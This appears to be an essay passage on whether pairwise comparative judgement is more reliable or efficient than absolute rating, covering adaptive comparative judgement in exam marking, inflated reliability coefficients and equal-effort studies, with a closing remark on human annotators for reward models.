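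The findings support Laming's claim most strongly when taken together. Spacing tones more widely does not greatly improve judgements of them, the previous tone affects those judgements, and a summary's score depends on the other five summaries in its batch. None of this would be expected if people stored absolute magnitudes. It makes sense if a judge who sees one item compares it with another that comes to mind, such as the last one she saw or a half-remembered good one. Nobody else knows what that other item is, and it may change from one judgement to the next. A comparative judgement replaces it with an item that the researcher has chosen and recorded. On this view, the judgement improves because the comparison item is known, not because comparing is a separate skill at which people are better. A rater who scores each summary beside a few fixed examples should therefore gain some of the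 same benefit.

Pollitt, the leading advocate of comparative judgement in English exams, used Laming's work to argue against conventional marking. If a marker who awards 14 out of 20 is really comparing the essay with others she remembers, an exam board may as well show her two essays and ask which is better. Pollitt built a marking method on this idea and argued that it also makes assessment more valid, because judges can look directly for the quality that matters instead of following somebody else's mark scheme. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs call this the "intrinsic validity" argument in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*.

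Their first objection is that exam researchers quote only half of what Laming said. He added that people's comparisons "are little better than ordinal", meaning that they give little more than an order. Much of his book is about how bad human judgement is, and he warns that people with no objective basis for a comparison are swayed by the slightest suggestion. He believed that people compare better than they rate, but he did not believe that they compare essays well. As Pollitt himself noted, Laming recommended limiting exams to questions that can be marked objectively.

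Kelly and colleagues also find Pollitt inconsistent about psychology. He used it to justify comparisons, but when critics asked whether exam scripts satisfied Thurstone's assumptions, he called the original psychological basis "unnecessary" because the method worked without it. Either argument could be reasonable, but if the evidence is that the method works in practice, experiments with tones add little and the argument has to depend on results from exams.

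### From tones to essays

Miller's limit applies to stimuli that differ in a single quality, but essays differ in more than one. When tones varied in both pitch and loudness, listeners conveyed 3.1 bits, more than for either quality alone but less than the 4.8-bit sum of the two limits. Pollack and a colleague then varied tones in six ways, with five levels of each, which made 15,625 different tones. Listeners rated each quality separately and conveyed 7.2 bits, as much as if they had identified about 150 tones without error. Miller concluded that people can make fairly crude judgements of several things at once. A marker who scores an essay separately for accuracy, structure and style is doing something similar, without comparing it to another essay. If she has to give one overall mark, however, she must still combine these impressions into a single number.

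Even for a single number, Miller's limit hardly restricts an ordinary rating scale. A seven-point scale can carry at most 2.8 bits, slightly more than the average capacity he found. He remarked that psychologists had long used seven points on the intuition that finer categories add little, and that Pollack's results supported this intuition, at least for pitch. By that standard, the 1–7 scale that InstructGPT's annotators used is about as fine as a person can use.

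Essays and summaries are also easier to describe than tones. Most people have no words for the difference between 400 and 430 Hz, and memory for pitch fades quickly. An annotator can remember for months that a summary with an invented finding should score no higher than 3, because the rule is in words. She can also keep examples of a 3 and a 5 beside her. The last summary she read can still influence her score, but she can check it against the rule and the examples, which Pollack's listeners did not have.

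Long texts probably reduce the advantage of comparisons as well. Studies of how fast memory for pitch fades used a comparison task, in which listeners judged whether two tones were the same. Listeners got worse as the gap between the tones grew, and worse again when a similar tone came in between. Comparing two summaries that each take a minute to read is more like comparing widely separated tones than tones heard back to back. Bramley suggested that judges of long scripts might even score each script in their heads against an internal standard and then compare the scores, which would mean making two absolute ratings and recording only which was higher.

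Pollack's limit of 2.5 bits applies to one person's judgement of one tone, whereas exam boards and developers can average several ratings of the same item. If nine raters each make an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the error in their average has a standard deviation of a third of a point. The average can also fall between the points of the scale, so it can separate items that no single rater could. Errors caused by the order of the items will mostly average out if each rater sees a different order, but errors caused by the mix of items will remain if every rater sees the same batch. The limit on identification therefore does not predict how accurate a set of averaged ratings will be, or how many comparisons would match that accuracy. Shah and colleagues later used crowd workers to study this trade-off between ratings and comparisons.

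Pollitt's argument about validity also needs evidence from essays. Kelly and colleagues point out that it rests on the collective view of experts, but its supporters rarely say who counts as an expert. Pollitt suggested that parents, politicians and journalists could try judging, and that an exam board might leave out the judgements of any who turned out to be "misfits", meaning that their choices differed from those of the other judges. But if an expert is anyone who agrees with the other judges, agreement among the experts is no evidence that they are right. Kelly and colleagues add that a pupil appealing against a grade can point to a mark scheme, but a record of lost comparisons does not explain why the judges preferred the other scripts.

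Jones and Inglis were surprised that Kelly and colleagues had cited them as believers in intrinsic validity. They agreed that intrinsic validity would be a weak basis for reform, but their reply does not discuss whether people compare better than they rate. Jones (2024) discusses that question in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*. He welcomes the critique as a needed counter to a literature written mostly by advocates, himself included, and accepts that removing misfitting judges is hard to reconcile with an appeal to collective expertise. He is less careful about the psychology. He writes that Thurstone's law "states that human beings are poor at making absolute judgements", but the law makes no claim about ratings.

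His better evidence is a 2015 study with Wheadon in which secondary-school pupils assessed one another's work. When the pupils made absolute judgements, the average correlation between raters was −.02, which is no agreement. When they compared pieces of work, the outcomes had an average reliability of .86. Because the study used schoolwork, the objections to reasoning from tones do not apply. But the second figure describes scores built from many comparisons, so it does not measure the error in a single comparison. Pupils who cannot agree on scores may also be a poor guide to trained markers, who have practice and a mark scheme.

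## Adaptive comparative judgement in exam marking

Some of the highest reliabilities in research on comparisons come from adaptive comparative judgement, an exam-marking method that uses the results so far to choose which pairs judges see next. Pollitt first proposed marking by comparison in 2004. In 2012, Whitehouse and Pollitt tried the adaptive version on 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The judges were teachers and examiners rather than pupils, and each essay appeared in only about twelve comparisons. The way the algorithm chooses pairs raises the reliability figure, and exam researchers have argued since 2015 about how much. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for premise 1 (a comparison contains less error than a rating) and premise 2 (comparisons give better estimates for the same effort).

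### How the algorithm chooses pairs

A set of 564 essays contains 158,766 possible pairs, and many of them would provide little information because one essay is clearly better. In the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical information in a comparison is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first essay wins. This is 0.25 for two essays of equal quality, but 0.045 for two essays three units apart on the log-odds scale, where the better one wins 95% of the time. A judge would need five or six comparisons of the second kind to provide as much information as one of the first.

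The algorithm therefore tries to pair essays of similar quality, although at the start it has no information about which these are. In Whitehouse and Pollitt's trial it worked as follows:

1. In the first round, the software pairs essays at random. A judge reads both essays on screen, picks the better one and moves on.
2. In the second and third rounds, it pairs essays that have won the same number of comparisons. Chess tournaments use this arrangement and call it the Swiss system.
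3. After the third round, it fits the model to all the results so far, which gives each essay a provisional estimate of quality.
4. From the fourth round on, it pairs essays whose estimates lie within a set distance of each other, and updates the estimates as results come in.

The judges stopped when each had made about 150 judgements, which took twelve and a half rounds. From the fourth round, the software also "chained" the pairs, keeping one essay on screen and replacing the other with a new one. Chaining reduced the amount of reading, so the average judge made 153 judgements but read only 186 different essays. It also makes the model's assumption that judgements are independent less plausible, because a judge who has just rejected an essay immediately sees it again.

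The model predicts the result of every comparison, so the software can identify judges whose choices often contradict the predictions. Whitehouse and Pollitt found four such judges among their 23. Three of the four had no relevant examining experience, and two taught only younger pupils. Judges who took longer to decide also tended to disagree more with the rest.

### The reliability claims

The geography essays came from an exam that students sat in 2011, and discussed whether soft engineering is a better way to manage river floods than hard engineering. None was longer than two pages. Sixteen judges had a day's training and the other seven had a phone briefing of about 40 minutes. The judges read two official statements of what matters in geography, rather than a mark scheme, and chose the essay in each pair that showed more evidence of it. The median time per judgement was 133 seconds.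 They made 3,519 comparisons, or 2.2% of the possible pairs.

Pollitt reported a similar result from a larger trial in the same year. His 54 judges made 8,161 comparisons of 1,000 pieces of writing by children aged 9 to 11, and the reliability was 0.96. In E-scape, an earlier project, Kimbell and colleagues had 28 teachers of design and technology, science and geography judge pupils' work, and reported a reliability of 0.95.

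Whitehouse and Pollitt compared their reliability of 0.97 with a figure of 0.59 for two markers who had scored answers to a similar geography question. Part of the gap comes from pooling, because the 0.97 is for a scale that combines about twelve comparisons per essay rather than for a single marker's score.

They also compared the scale with the marks the essays had received in the real exam. The correlation was 0.63, which they called very low by the standards of this research. Noise in the marks can explain some of the shortfall. If the marks have a reliability of 0.59, even a perfect measure of the same quality would correlate with them at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.59. The rest may be because the judges valued something different. Several of them praised the strength of a candidate's argument in their comments, but the words "argue" and "argument" do not appear in the mark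 scheme.

### What the coefficient measures

All three trials used scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variance in scale values that is not measurement error. Its formula is

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

where $SD^2$ is the variance of the estimated scale values and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. The reasoning is that an estimate consists of a true value plus an error, so the variance of the estimates is the true variance plus the error variance. If the estimates have a variance of 4 and the mean squared error is 0.4, the true variance must be about 3.6, and the coefficient is 3.6/4 = 0.90. For the geography essays the standard deviation was 4.96 and the typical error 0.81. Squaring them gives 24.6 and 0.66, and a coefficient of 0.97.

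Exam researchers borrowed this formula from the Rasch models they use for test questions. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Scale Separation Reliability* that nobody had checked whether the formula means the same thing for comparisons. One difference is that both numbers in the formula come from the fitted model. If the estimates are spread too far apart, the formula counts the extra spread as real differences between essays.

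The spread of the geography essays was suspiciously wide, with a standard deviation of 4.96 on a log-odds scale. Judges comparing two essays one standard deviation apart would almost always agree, choosing the better one about 143 times for each time they chose the other. Yet two markers had agreed only moderately on essays of this kind.

### How choosing close pairs stretches the scale

Suppose eight scripts are equally good and the judges choose by tossing a coin. After three Swiss rounds, one script will have won all three comparisons, three will have won two, three will have won one, and one will have won none. Random pairing would produce roughly the same numbers of wins, but against different opponents. Under Swiss pairing, the top script's third win is over another script that had won its first two comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives more credit for beating a strong opponent,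 so it places the top script higher than it would after three wins over randomly chosen opponents.

Hamilton and Tawn explain the problem in the same way. When a judge compares two strong scripts of similar quality, one has to win, and its estimate then rises sharply because it has beaten a strong script. If judges compared the two many times, the wins would even out, but in practice they may compare them only once.

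The later rounds do little to correct the error. Once the estimates of the top and bottom scripts are far apart, the algorithm stops pairing them, so no judge can show that they are equally good. The distance between them then depends on a chain of small gaps between neighbouring scripts, many of which were widened by luck. If this doubled every distance in the worked example, the variance would rise from 4 to 16. Even if the mean squared error also doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8, the coefficient would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, although the judges had provided no better information.

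Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate reliability coefficients. They obtained coefficients above 0.8 from random data, where the true reliability is zero because there is no real order to find. Whitehouse and Pollitt had read a high coefficient as a sign that judges were consistent with one another, but the simulation shows that adaptive pairing can produce a high coefficient without such consistency.

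Hamilton and Tawn simulated scripts that did differ. They gave 100 scripts true values with a standard deviation of 2, then simulated 20 rounds of comparisons 1,000 times for each design. With random pairs, all four statistical corrections they tried kept the estimates close to the true values. With Swiss pairs, all four placed good scripts too high and poor ones too low, and only one recovered a standard deviation near 2. The other three included the correction most common in exam software.

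### A test on real essays

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations did not resemble real judging. But the spread he considered realistic came from earlier adaptive trials, and the question was whether those trials had exaggerated the spread. Settling the dispute required judging real essays both with and without adaptive pairing.

Bramley and Sylvia Vitello ran such a study with 150 essays from a 2014 GCSE English exam, which pupils in England take at about 16. Candidates had written a diary entry or blog on the subject "…and it made me change my mind". The essays averaged about 500 words, according to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, a later study of the same scripts. One group of examiners compared them in adaptively chosen pairs and another group compared them in random pairs. The first group also compared 20 of the essays in an all-play-all design,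 in which nearly every essay met every other. Hamilton and Tawn later reanalysed the data, and give these details of the three designs:

| Design | Essays | Judges | Comparisons per essay | Standard deviation of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pairs | 150 | 18 | 14.4 | 4.65 |
| Random pairs | 150 | 16 | 13.3 | 1.77 |
| All three sets of results together | 150 | 34 | 31.3 | 1.52 |

The adaptive design made the same essays look about three times as spread out as the full data did. The researchers could measure this stretching because the all-play-all results included direct comparisons between essays of very different quality. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, presented at a conference, Vitello and Bramley (2017) reported a reliability of 0.97 for the adaptive design, which fell to 0.82 on the all-play-all scale, and 0.70 for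 random pairs. Their final analysis changed the 0.82 to 0.84 and the 0.70 to 0.72.

A rough calculation confirms that a reliability of 0.97 was not possible. One comparison provides at most 0.25 units of information, so after 14.4 comparisons an essay's squared error can hardly be smaller than 1/(14.4 × 0.25), or 0.28. The variance of the essays, estimated from the full data, is about 2.3. Even if every comparison had been between perfectly matched essays, the reliability could not have been much above 2.3/(2.3 + 0.28), or 0.89.

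Measurement error makes up 3% of the variance in the scores at a reliability of 0.97 and 16% at 0.84, about five times as much. A reliability of 0.84 is still respectable, and higher than the 0.72 from random pairs. An examiner using random pairs would need about twice as many comparisons to get from 0.72 to 0.84, by the usual formula for the effect of collecting more data. So adaptive pairing may be considerably more efficient, as its advocates say, even after the correction.

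However, the random design's scale correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for another essay by the same candidates. If the adaptive scale contained much less error, it should have predicted those marks better. The two designs used different judges, which could account for a small difference either way.

### The reply and the repair

Defenders of the method disputed the critique, but they also changed the algorithm. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, an article by a company that sells adaptive judging software, accepts that the inflation was real and attributes it to the combination of aggressive adaptive pairing and very few comparisons per script. It credits Kimbell and colleagues with working with software developers, including the company's own, to refine the pairing. They also advised users to read the coefficient alongside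 other evidence instead of treating it as a mark of quality.

Two other companies responded by relying less on adaptive pairing. Hamilton and Tawn report that Digital Assess, whose platform used Pollitt's method, made its pairing less adaptive. No More Marking, which runs the largest platform, stopped researching its own adaptive algorithm.

Hamilton and Tawn regret this caution because it gives up some of the efficiency of comparing close pairs. They would keep the adaptive pairing and correct the estimates. The correction that worked in their simulations adds a small, equal number of imaginary wins and losses between every two scripts, even between very good and very poor scripts, which the algorithm never pairs. This brings the ends of the scale closer together. On Bramley and Vitello's adaptive data, the correction cut the standard deviation from 4.6 to 1.9, and a stronger version cut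 it to 1.4, close to the value from the full data. The common correction left it at 3.8.

It is hard to know how strong the correction should be. The stronger version over-corrected the results from random pairs, and the right strength may depend on the true spread of the scripts, which is what the examiner is trying to find out. Hamilton and Tawn therefore also propose a bootstrap, in which an analyst simulates the whole assessment with known values, measures how far the algorithm exaggerates them, and adjusts the real estimates to match. In simulations this removed most of the bias, but it requires the exact pairing algorithm. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to the English essays because the algorithm's specification was unavailable.

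There is some evidence that the newer algorithms give more believable reliability figures. RM Compare's *Adaptivity* shows a session that reached a reliability of 0.86 after twelve rounds, which is near Bramley and Vitello's corrected value and well below Pollitt's 0.96. The company also cites a study of spoken language by Wang and Zheng, in which scripts' ranks agreed closely with experts' scores on a detailed rubric. This is good evidence because the rubric scores don't come from the comparisons. But one session and one study, both chosen by the company selling the product, cannot show that the problem is solved in general.

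### Splitting the judges

Researchers can check the coefficient by dividing the judges into two groups at random, fitting a separate scale to each group's comparisons, and correlating the two sets of scores. They repeat this, often 100 or 1,000 times, and take the average or median correlation as the split-half reliability. This shows whether another panel of judges would have produced much the same scores, which an exam board is likely to want to know.

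Each half uses only half of the comparisons, so the split-half correlation underestimates the reliability of the whole panel. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by converting a correlation of $\rho$ into $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, so 0.70 becomes 0.82. The formula was designed for tests made up of separate questions and is an approximation when applied to panels of judges.

Verhavert and colleagues compared scale separation reliability with split-half reliability in 27 sets of comparisons, which averaged 51 items and 28 judges, and concluded that the first is a good estimate of the second. They used a loose standard for agreement, counting differences of up to 0.3 as small. They also tested whether scale separation reliability shows how closely the scores match the true scores, using the whole panel's scores as a substitute for the true ones, and got mixed results.

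In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) asked the researchers behind 102 papers for their original data. They obtained a larger and more varied collection of 101 judging sessions, about a quarter of them from outside education. Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, the coefficient averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. The sessions differed in other ways, but the gap is in the direction expected from Bramley's critique. Kinnear and colleagues therefore excluded the adaptive sessions from their study of how the two measures are related.

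In the 64 sessions that Kinnear and colleagues knew to be non-adaptive, the coefficient and the split-half correlation were correlated at 0.86, but their values differed considerably. On the best-fitting line, a coefficient of 0.90 corresponds to a split-half correlation of about 0.77, and a coefficient of 0.70 corresponds to only 0.38, or 0.55 after the Spearman–Brown correction. Researchers had usually accepted any coefficient above 0.70. Kinnear and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.80 instead, because when half a panel had a coefficient above 0.80, its scores correlated above 0.70 with those of the other half in 32 of 35 cases.

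The two measures can also differ widely. In one unpublished study with nine novice judges, the coefficient was 0.76 and the split-half correlation was 0.26. The small number of judgements may partly explain the gap, but Kinnear and colleagues also note that split-half reliability is sensitive to differences of opinion between judges. If some judges reward accuracy and others reward style, the pooled results may give each script a fairly precise position for that panel, but a panel with a different mix of opinions would put the scripts in a different order.

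Crompvoets and colleagues (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, include this among the situations in which scale separation reliability can be too high, along with certain kinds of adaptive pairing and, possibly, scripts that differ little in quality (a true variance below 1). Their evidence comes from simulations, where the researcher knows the true values and can calculate the real reliability as the squared correlation between those values and the estimates. They point out that a reliability estimate should err on the low side so that it never overstates the assessment's reliability. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) suggests moving towards measures that directly show how uncertain each script's rank is.

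Splitting the judges into two groups and comparing their results is a weaker check on reliability when the pairing is adaptive. The algorithm uses all the judges' earlier decisions to choose each pair, so the comparisons in one group depend partly on what the other group decided. The safest test is to have a separate panel judge the same scripts from the start, which costs twice as much.

### How many comparisons a script needs

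Advice on the number of comparisons is easy to misread because researchers count them in two ways. If judges make 1,000 comparisons among 100 scripts, there are ten comparisons per script, but each script appears in twenty on average because each comparison involves two scripts. The figures below are appearances per script.

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, a later study by Verhavert and colleagues, covered 49 assessments and found that reliability depended on the number of comparisons. Kinnear and colleagues quote its guideline that each script should appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability coefficient of 0.70 and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. They themselves recommend "ten comparisons for every representation", where a representation is whatever the judges compare. Under their paper's definition, this probably means that each representation appears twenty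 times.

Crompvoets and colleagues recommend 41 comparisons per item. With few comparisons, the estimates spread out too far even when the pairs are random, and the reliability coefficient is itself unreliable. In simulations, they added comparisons one at a time to sets of 20 to 100 items to find when the variance of the estimates settled near its true value. They warn that the recommendation depends partly on the number of items and how much the items differ.

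| Source | Appearances per script | Purpose | Comparisons for 1,000 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues' meta-analysis | 10–14 | Coefficient of 0.70 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Verhavert and colleagues' meta-analysis | 26–37 | Coefficient of 0.90 | 13,000–18,500 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | About 20 | Generally sufficient reliability | 10,000 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | 41 | An accurate coefficient | 20,500 |

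These numbers are averages, and the number of appearances explained only 28% of the variation in the coefficient across Kinnear and colleagues' non-adaptive sessions. Their data also show no sharp threshold at twenty, since sessions with 37 or more appearances had significantly higher split-half reliability than those with 20 to 36. Their regression predicts a split-half correlation of about 0.66 for a typical session with twenty appearances per item, or 0.79 after correction. With random pairing and about twelve appearances per script, roughly the number Whitehouse and Pollitt used, the corrected figure would be about 0.77, whereas the adaptive trials reported 0.95 or more from similar numbers of comparisons.

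The coefficient also depends on what people are judging. In three sessions where members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas, it stayed below 0.80 even though each item appeared more than 100 times. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that this is because people's tastes in food differ.

RM Compare cites the same paper to justify planning adaptive sessions around ten comparisons per item. This goes beyond the evidence because the analysis behind the recommendation excluded adaptive sessions, and "ten comparisons per item" probably means that each item appears twenty times. The company advises continuing if the reliability coefficient has not reached 0.80, but that coefficient may be too high in an adaptive session.

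Underestimating the number of comparisons needed can make the method look much faster than it is. Whitehouse and Pollitt estimated that 60 judges could handle one essay from each of the exam's 23,000 candidates if each judge worked for nearly 15 hours. At 133 seconds per judgement, that allows about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per essay. Their trial used more than six per essay, and at that rate each judge would need about 88 hours.

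## Comparison and marking at equal effort

Researchers who compare the two methods often set a score based on many readings of each script against a mark based on one. No More Marking's *How long does it take to assess one class's essays* does this for a class of 30, contrasting the company's standard 20 readings per essay with ordinary marking, in which one teacher reads each essay once. The company says that the comparisons take half as long, at 30 seconds each, and are more reliable. Any gain in reliability could come from people being good at comparing, from the 20 readings or from the number of different judges.

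More readings can account for a lot. If one marker's scores have a reliability of $\rho$, the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of $n$ markers a reliability of

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Whitehouse and Pollitt used a reliability of 0.59 as their benchmark for marking. At that level, the combined marks of twelve markers would have a reliability of 0.95, close to the probably inflated 0.97 from about twelve comparisons per essay. But twelve full markings would take far longer than twelve comparisons. A fair test of premise 2, that comparisons give better estimates for the same effort, has to equalise the number of judges, the number of readings or the time spent.

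### Ofqual's three methods

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, tried to compare the methods fairly. In *Rank ordering versus marking*, Holmes, Black and Morin took three questions from the 2016 AS history exams, one each from the exam boards AQA, OCR and Pearson. All three asked candidates to analyse historical sources, a task that examiners find hard to mark consistently. For each question, they drew 60 answers at random and had examiners put them in order in three ways.

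The first method was ordinary marking, which six to eight examiners had done with a mark scheme in a companion study. For the other two methods, Ofqual recruited 12 to 15 examiners per question and trained them for a day. They used a "construct map", a diagram of the qualities of a good answer, instead of a mark scheme. In anchored rank ordering, each examiner sorted all 60 answers on paper by placing them among six or seven examples of known quality. In paired comparison, the same examiners each judged 60 random pairs online, so each answer appeared in 23 to 27 comparisons. Half the examiners did the ranking first, and the other half did the comparisons first.

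Holmes and colleagues measured accuracy against the ranking of the answers by the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper. Individual examiners' rankings correlated with that ranking at 0.59 on average, and their marks at 0.57, a difference that could easily be chance. Paired comparison could not be tested this way because its statistical model merges everyone's choices into a single order. The researchers therefore also correlated each method's pooled order with the candidates' marks on the other component of the AS exam, a correlation they call predictive value.

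| Question | Marking | Anchored rank ordering | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQA | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| OCR | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Pearson | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

With only 60 answers per question, chance could produce gaps of this size, and the averages are nearly identical. The methods also put the answers in much the same order, with marking and paired comparison correlating at 0.85.

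These figures are based on all the data from each method, so they do not compare the methods at equal effort. To make that comparison, Holmes and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the Pearson data. One examiner's marks had a predictive value of 0.47, and the average of two examiners' marks had 0.54. Comparisons reached 0.48 with about 130 judgements, or 4.2 per answer, and 0.55 with about 155, or 5 per answer. A comparison took five minutes on average and covered two answers, so matching single marking took 10.5 minutes per answer and matching double marking took 12.5. Holmes and colleagues estimated that one marking takes up to 15 minutes. On that estimate, comparisons take a little less time than single marking and less than half as long as double marking.

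Staufenberg, in *New method of exams marking ‘could transform’ teacher workload*, reported in the newspaper Schools Week that Ofqual had found comparisons as reliable as double marking and "significantly" quicker. Ofqual's report includes the claim about speed but does not fully support the one about reliability. Holmes and colleagues wrote that they could not directly compare the reliability of paired comparison with that of the other methods, though they found that the methods matched in predictive value.

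The claim about speed is also weaker than it looks, because nobody timed the marking. The 15-minute figure comes from examiners' recollections of how long the anchored ranking took, which ranged from 4 to 40 hours for the whole set. Holmes and colleagues assumed that marking would take about as long. Double marking would be quicker than comparing if marking an answer took less than about six minutes, which is quite possible for the Pearson question because it was worth only 12 marks. The figure of five minutes per comparison may also be too high, because it is an average over all three questions and the median for the Pearson question was three minutes.

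The statistical model also began to fail below about 150 comparisons, so an exam board could not safely plan to stop at 155. Holmes and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of extra judgements, which would use up some of the time saved.

In *Comparative Judgement is a better predictor of marks than marking!*, a post on No More Marking's blog, Wheadon (2018) claimed that the reliability of comparisons continues to rise "exponentially compared to marking" after five judgements per script. But Ofqual's predictive values level off. They rose from 0.48 to 0.55 when the number of comparisons increased from 130 to 155, and only to 0.66 after another 550.

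Still, 0.66 is a good result for the effort. The full set of Pearson comparisons took about 60 hours, while three examiners' pooled rankings took about 44 hours and had a predictive value of 0.58. This would be fair evidence for premise 2 if the other two questions had shown the same pattern, but on the AQA question the comparisons took even longer and had the lowest predictive value of the three methods.

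### Comparisons made out of marks

In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, Benton and Gallacher tried to separate the effect of comparing essays from the effects of everything that usually accompanies it. They used the 150 English essays and the random-pair comparisons from Bramley and Vitello's study of adaptive pairing. Seventeen other examiners had each marked all 150 essays in the ordinary way for an unrelated project.

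This let Benton and Gallacher recreate the comparison study using only the marks. If the tenth judge had compared essays 108 and 20, for example, Benton and Gallacher looked up the tenth marker's marks for those two essays and recorded a win for the one with the higher mark, choosing at random if the marks were equal. They did this for every comparison and fitted the same statistical model to the results. The new dataset had the same pairs and the same number of judgements per essay as the original. Differences in marker severity cancelled out here too, because both marks in a pair came from the same marker. But the markers had scored the essays one at a time instead of comparing them.

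They then correlated each method's scores with the candidates' results in two other assessments, a piece of English Language coursework and the whole English Literature GCSE. "Adjusted" marks are those they rescaled to give every marker the same average and spread.

| Source of the scores | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with Language coursework | Correlation with Literature GCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
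| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One adjusted mark | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two adjusted marks, averaged | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons made out of marks | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Real comparisons beat a single mark by 0.09 on the Language coursework and 0.07 on Literature. Adjusting the single mark for the marker's severity and spread adds 0.03 for Language and 0.04 for Literature. Replacing it with comparisons derived from many people's marks adds another 0.05 and 0.07. Replacing those with real comparisons adds 0.01 for Language and subtracts 0.04 for Literature. Benton and Gallacher conclude that there is "nothing magical about placing two essays next to each other". In these essays, more than half of the gain came from having more judgements and the rest came from the statistical adjustment, with no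 detectable contribution from comparing itself.

With about 125 candidates, the test could have missed a small benefit from comparing. The judges who made the comparisons had marked this exam paper before and the markers had not, which should have helped the comparisons. So there is no sign here that Premise 1 holds for essays, although it held by a wide margin for tones, and people may be no better at comparing two 500-word essays than at scoring each of them.

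Comparing was much faster, though. Judges spent 3.5 minutes on a pair, or 1.75 minutes per essay, while marking an essay took about 7 minutes. Their choices were about as good as those derived from marks, so an exam board that could record only which essay was better should use comparisons. But a mark also shows how much better, and two adjusted marks took 14 minutes and matched real comparisons that took 23.5.

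The 7-minute figure is rough. The markers estimated that they spent about 11 minutes on two questions together, and dividing that time in proportion to the marks available gives 8 minutes for the essay. The conclusion still holds at 8 minutes, because double marking takes less time than comparative judgement until a single marking takes nearly 12 minutes.

In *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, Jones (2025) reanalysed published studies using raw scores from the comparisons instead of modelled ones, and found lower reliability and validity in only about a fifth of cases. This is compatible with Benton and Gallacher's result, because a judge's severity cancels out in a comparison even without a statistical model.

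### Reliability per hour

The most direct way to compare the methods is to assign judges to each at random and time them. Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2017), in *Teksten beoordelen met criterialijsten of via paarsgewijze vergelijking*, did this with 35 texts. One group scored the texts with a rubric, a list of criteria with a standard for each, and the other compared them in pairs. The two methods took a similar amount of time to reach a stable rank order.

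A smaller study is more favourable to comparisons. In *Improving Self-Reflection Assessment Practices*, Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues had eight experienced raters compare 22 medical students' reflections on their clinical work, which pairs of raters had already scored with a rubric. Two rubric scores per text gave a reliability of 0.56 and took about 24 minutes per text. Comparisons reached 0.55 in 22 minutes and 0.70 in 28. By the Spearman–Brown formula, rubric scoring would need nearly four raters and 44 minutes per text to reach 0.70.

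Some of that advantage probably comes from the study design. An administrator estimated the time for rubric scoring, whereas software recorded the time for comparisons. Each rater also saw each text more than twice on average, and the raters said the work got easier once texts reappeared. The reliability figures also come from different formulas, and the formula for comparisons tends to give higher values than the agreement between separate panels of judges.

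Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, timed comparisons at 94 seconds and rubric scores at 119 seconds, and needed about nine comparisons per essay for a reliability above 0.80. Nine comparisons take about seven minutes per essay, even when each one counts towards two essays, while three raters could score the essay with the rubric in a combined six minutes.

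All these studies compare a quick, simple judgement with a slower, more detailed one. Benton and Gallacher ended by asking whether examiners could give each essay an intuitive score from 1 to 10 and researchers could then analyse the scores statistically. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested a similar method, which they call levels-only marking. The examiner picks a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, without deciding where in the level the essay belongs. They recruited 15 examiners and used 450 GCSE English essays, with a separate set of 150 for each new method. Predictive value here is the correlation between an essay's score and the candidate's mark for a similar essay in another exam.

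| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels-only marking | 1 | 52 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only marking | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Ranking in packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.58 |
| Paired comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Paired comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |

Three levels-only marks took about as long as one ordinary mark and predicted the other essay statistically significantly better. Paired comparison also predicted it significantly better than ordinary marking, but only with nearly 19 comparisons per essay, which would take 568 hours per 1,000 essays. The differences between the three new methods were not significant, partly because each method had its own essays. The low figure for ranking may be due to its sample, since the ordinary marks for those essays were also the poorest predictors.

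An ordinary marking took 8.9 minutes, a levels-only marking took 3.1, and a comparison took 3.7, or about 1.8 per essay. Switching from ordinary marking to comparison therefore saves about 7.1 minutes per reading, and simplifying the mark scheme alone saves 5.8. These figures suggest that about four-fifths of the saving comes from asking examiners an easier question and the rest from comparing. The share from the easier question may be somewhat lower, because the ordinary markings came from a real exam, where examiners may take more care than in a study.

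An annotator who scores a summary from 1 to 7 is doing something much closer to levels-only marking than to marking with a 40-mark scheme. Developers of reward models therefore cannot assume that pairwise comparisons would save them as much time as they save an exam board.

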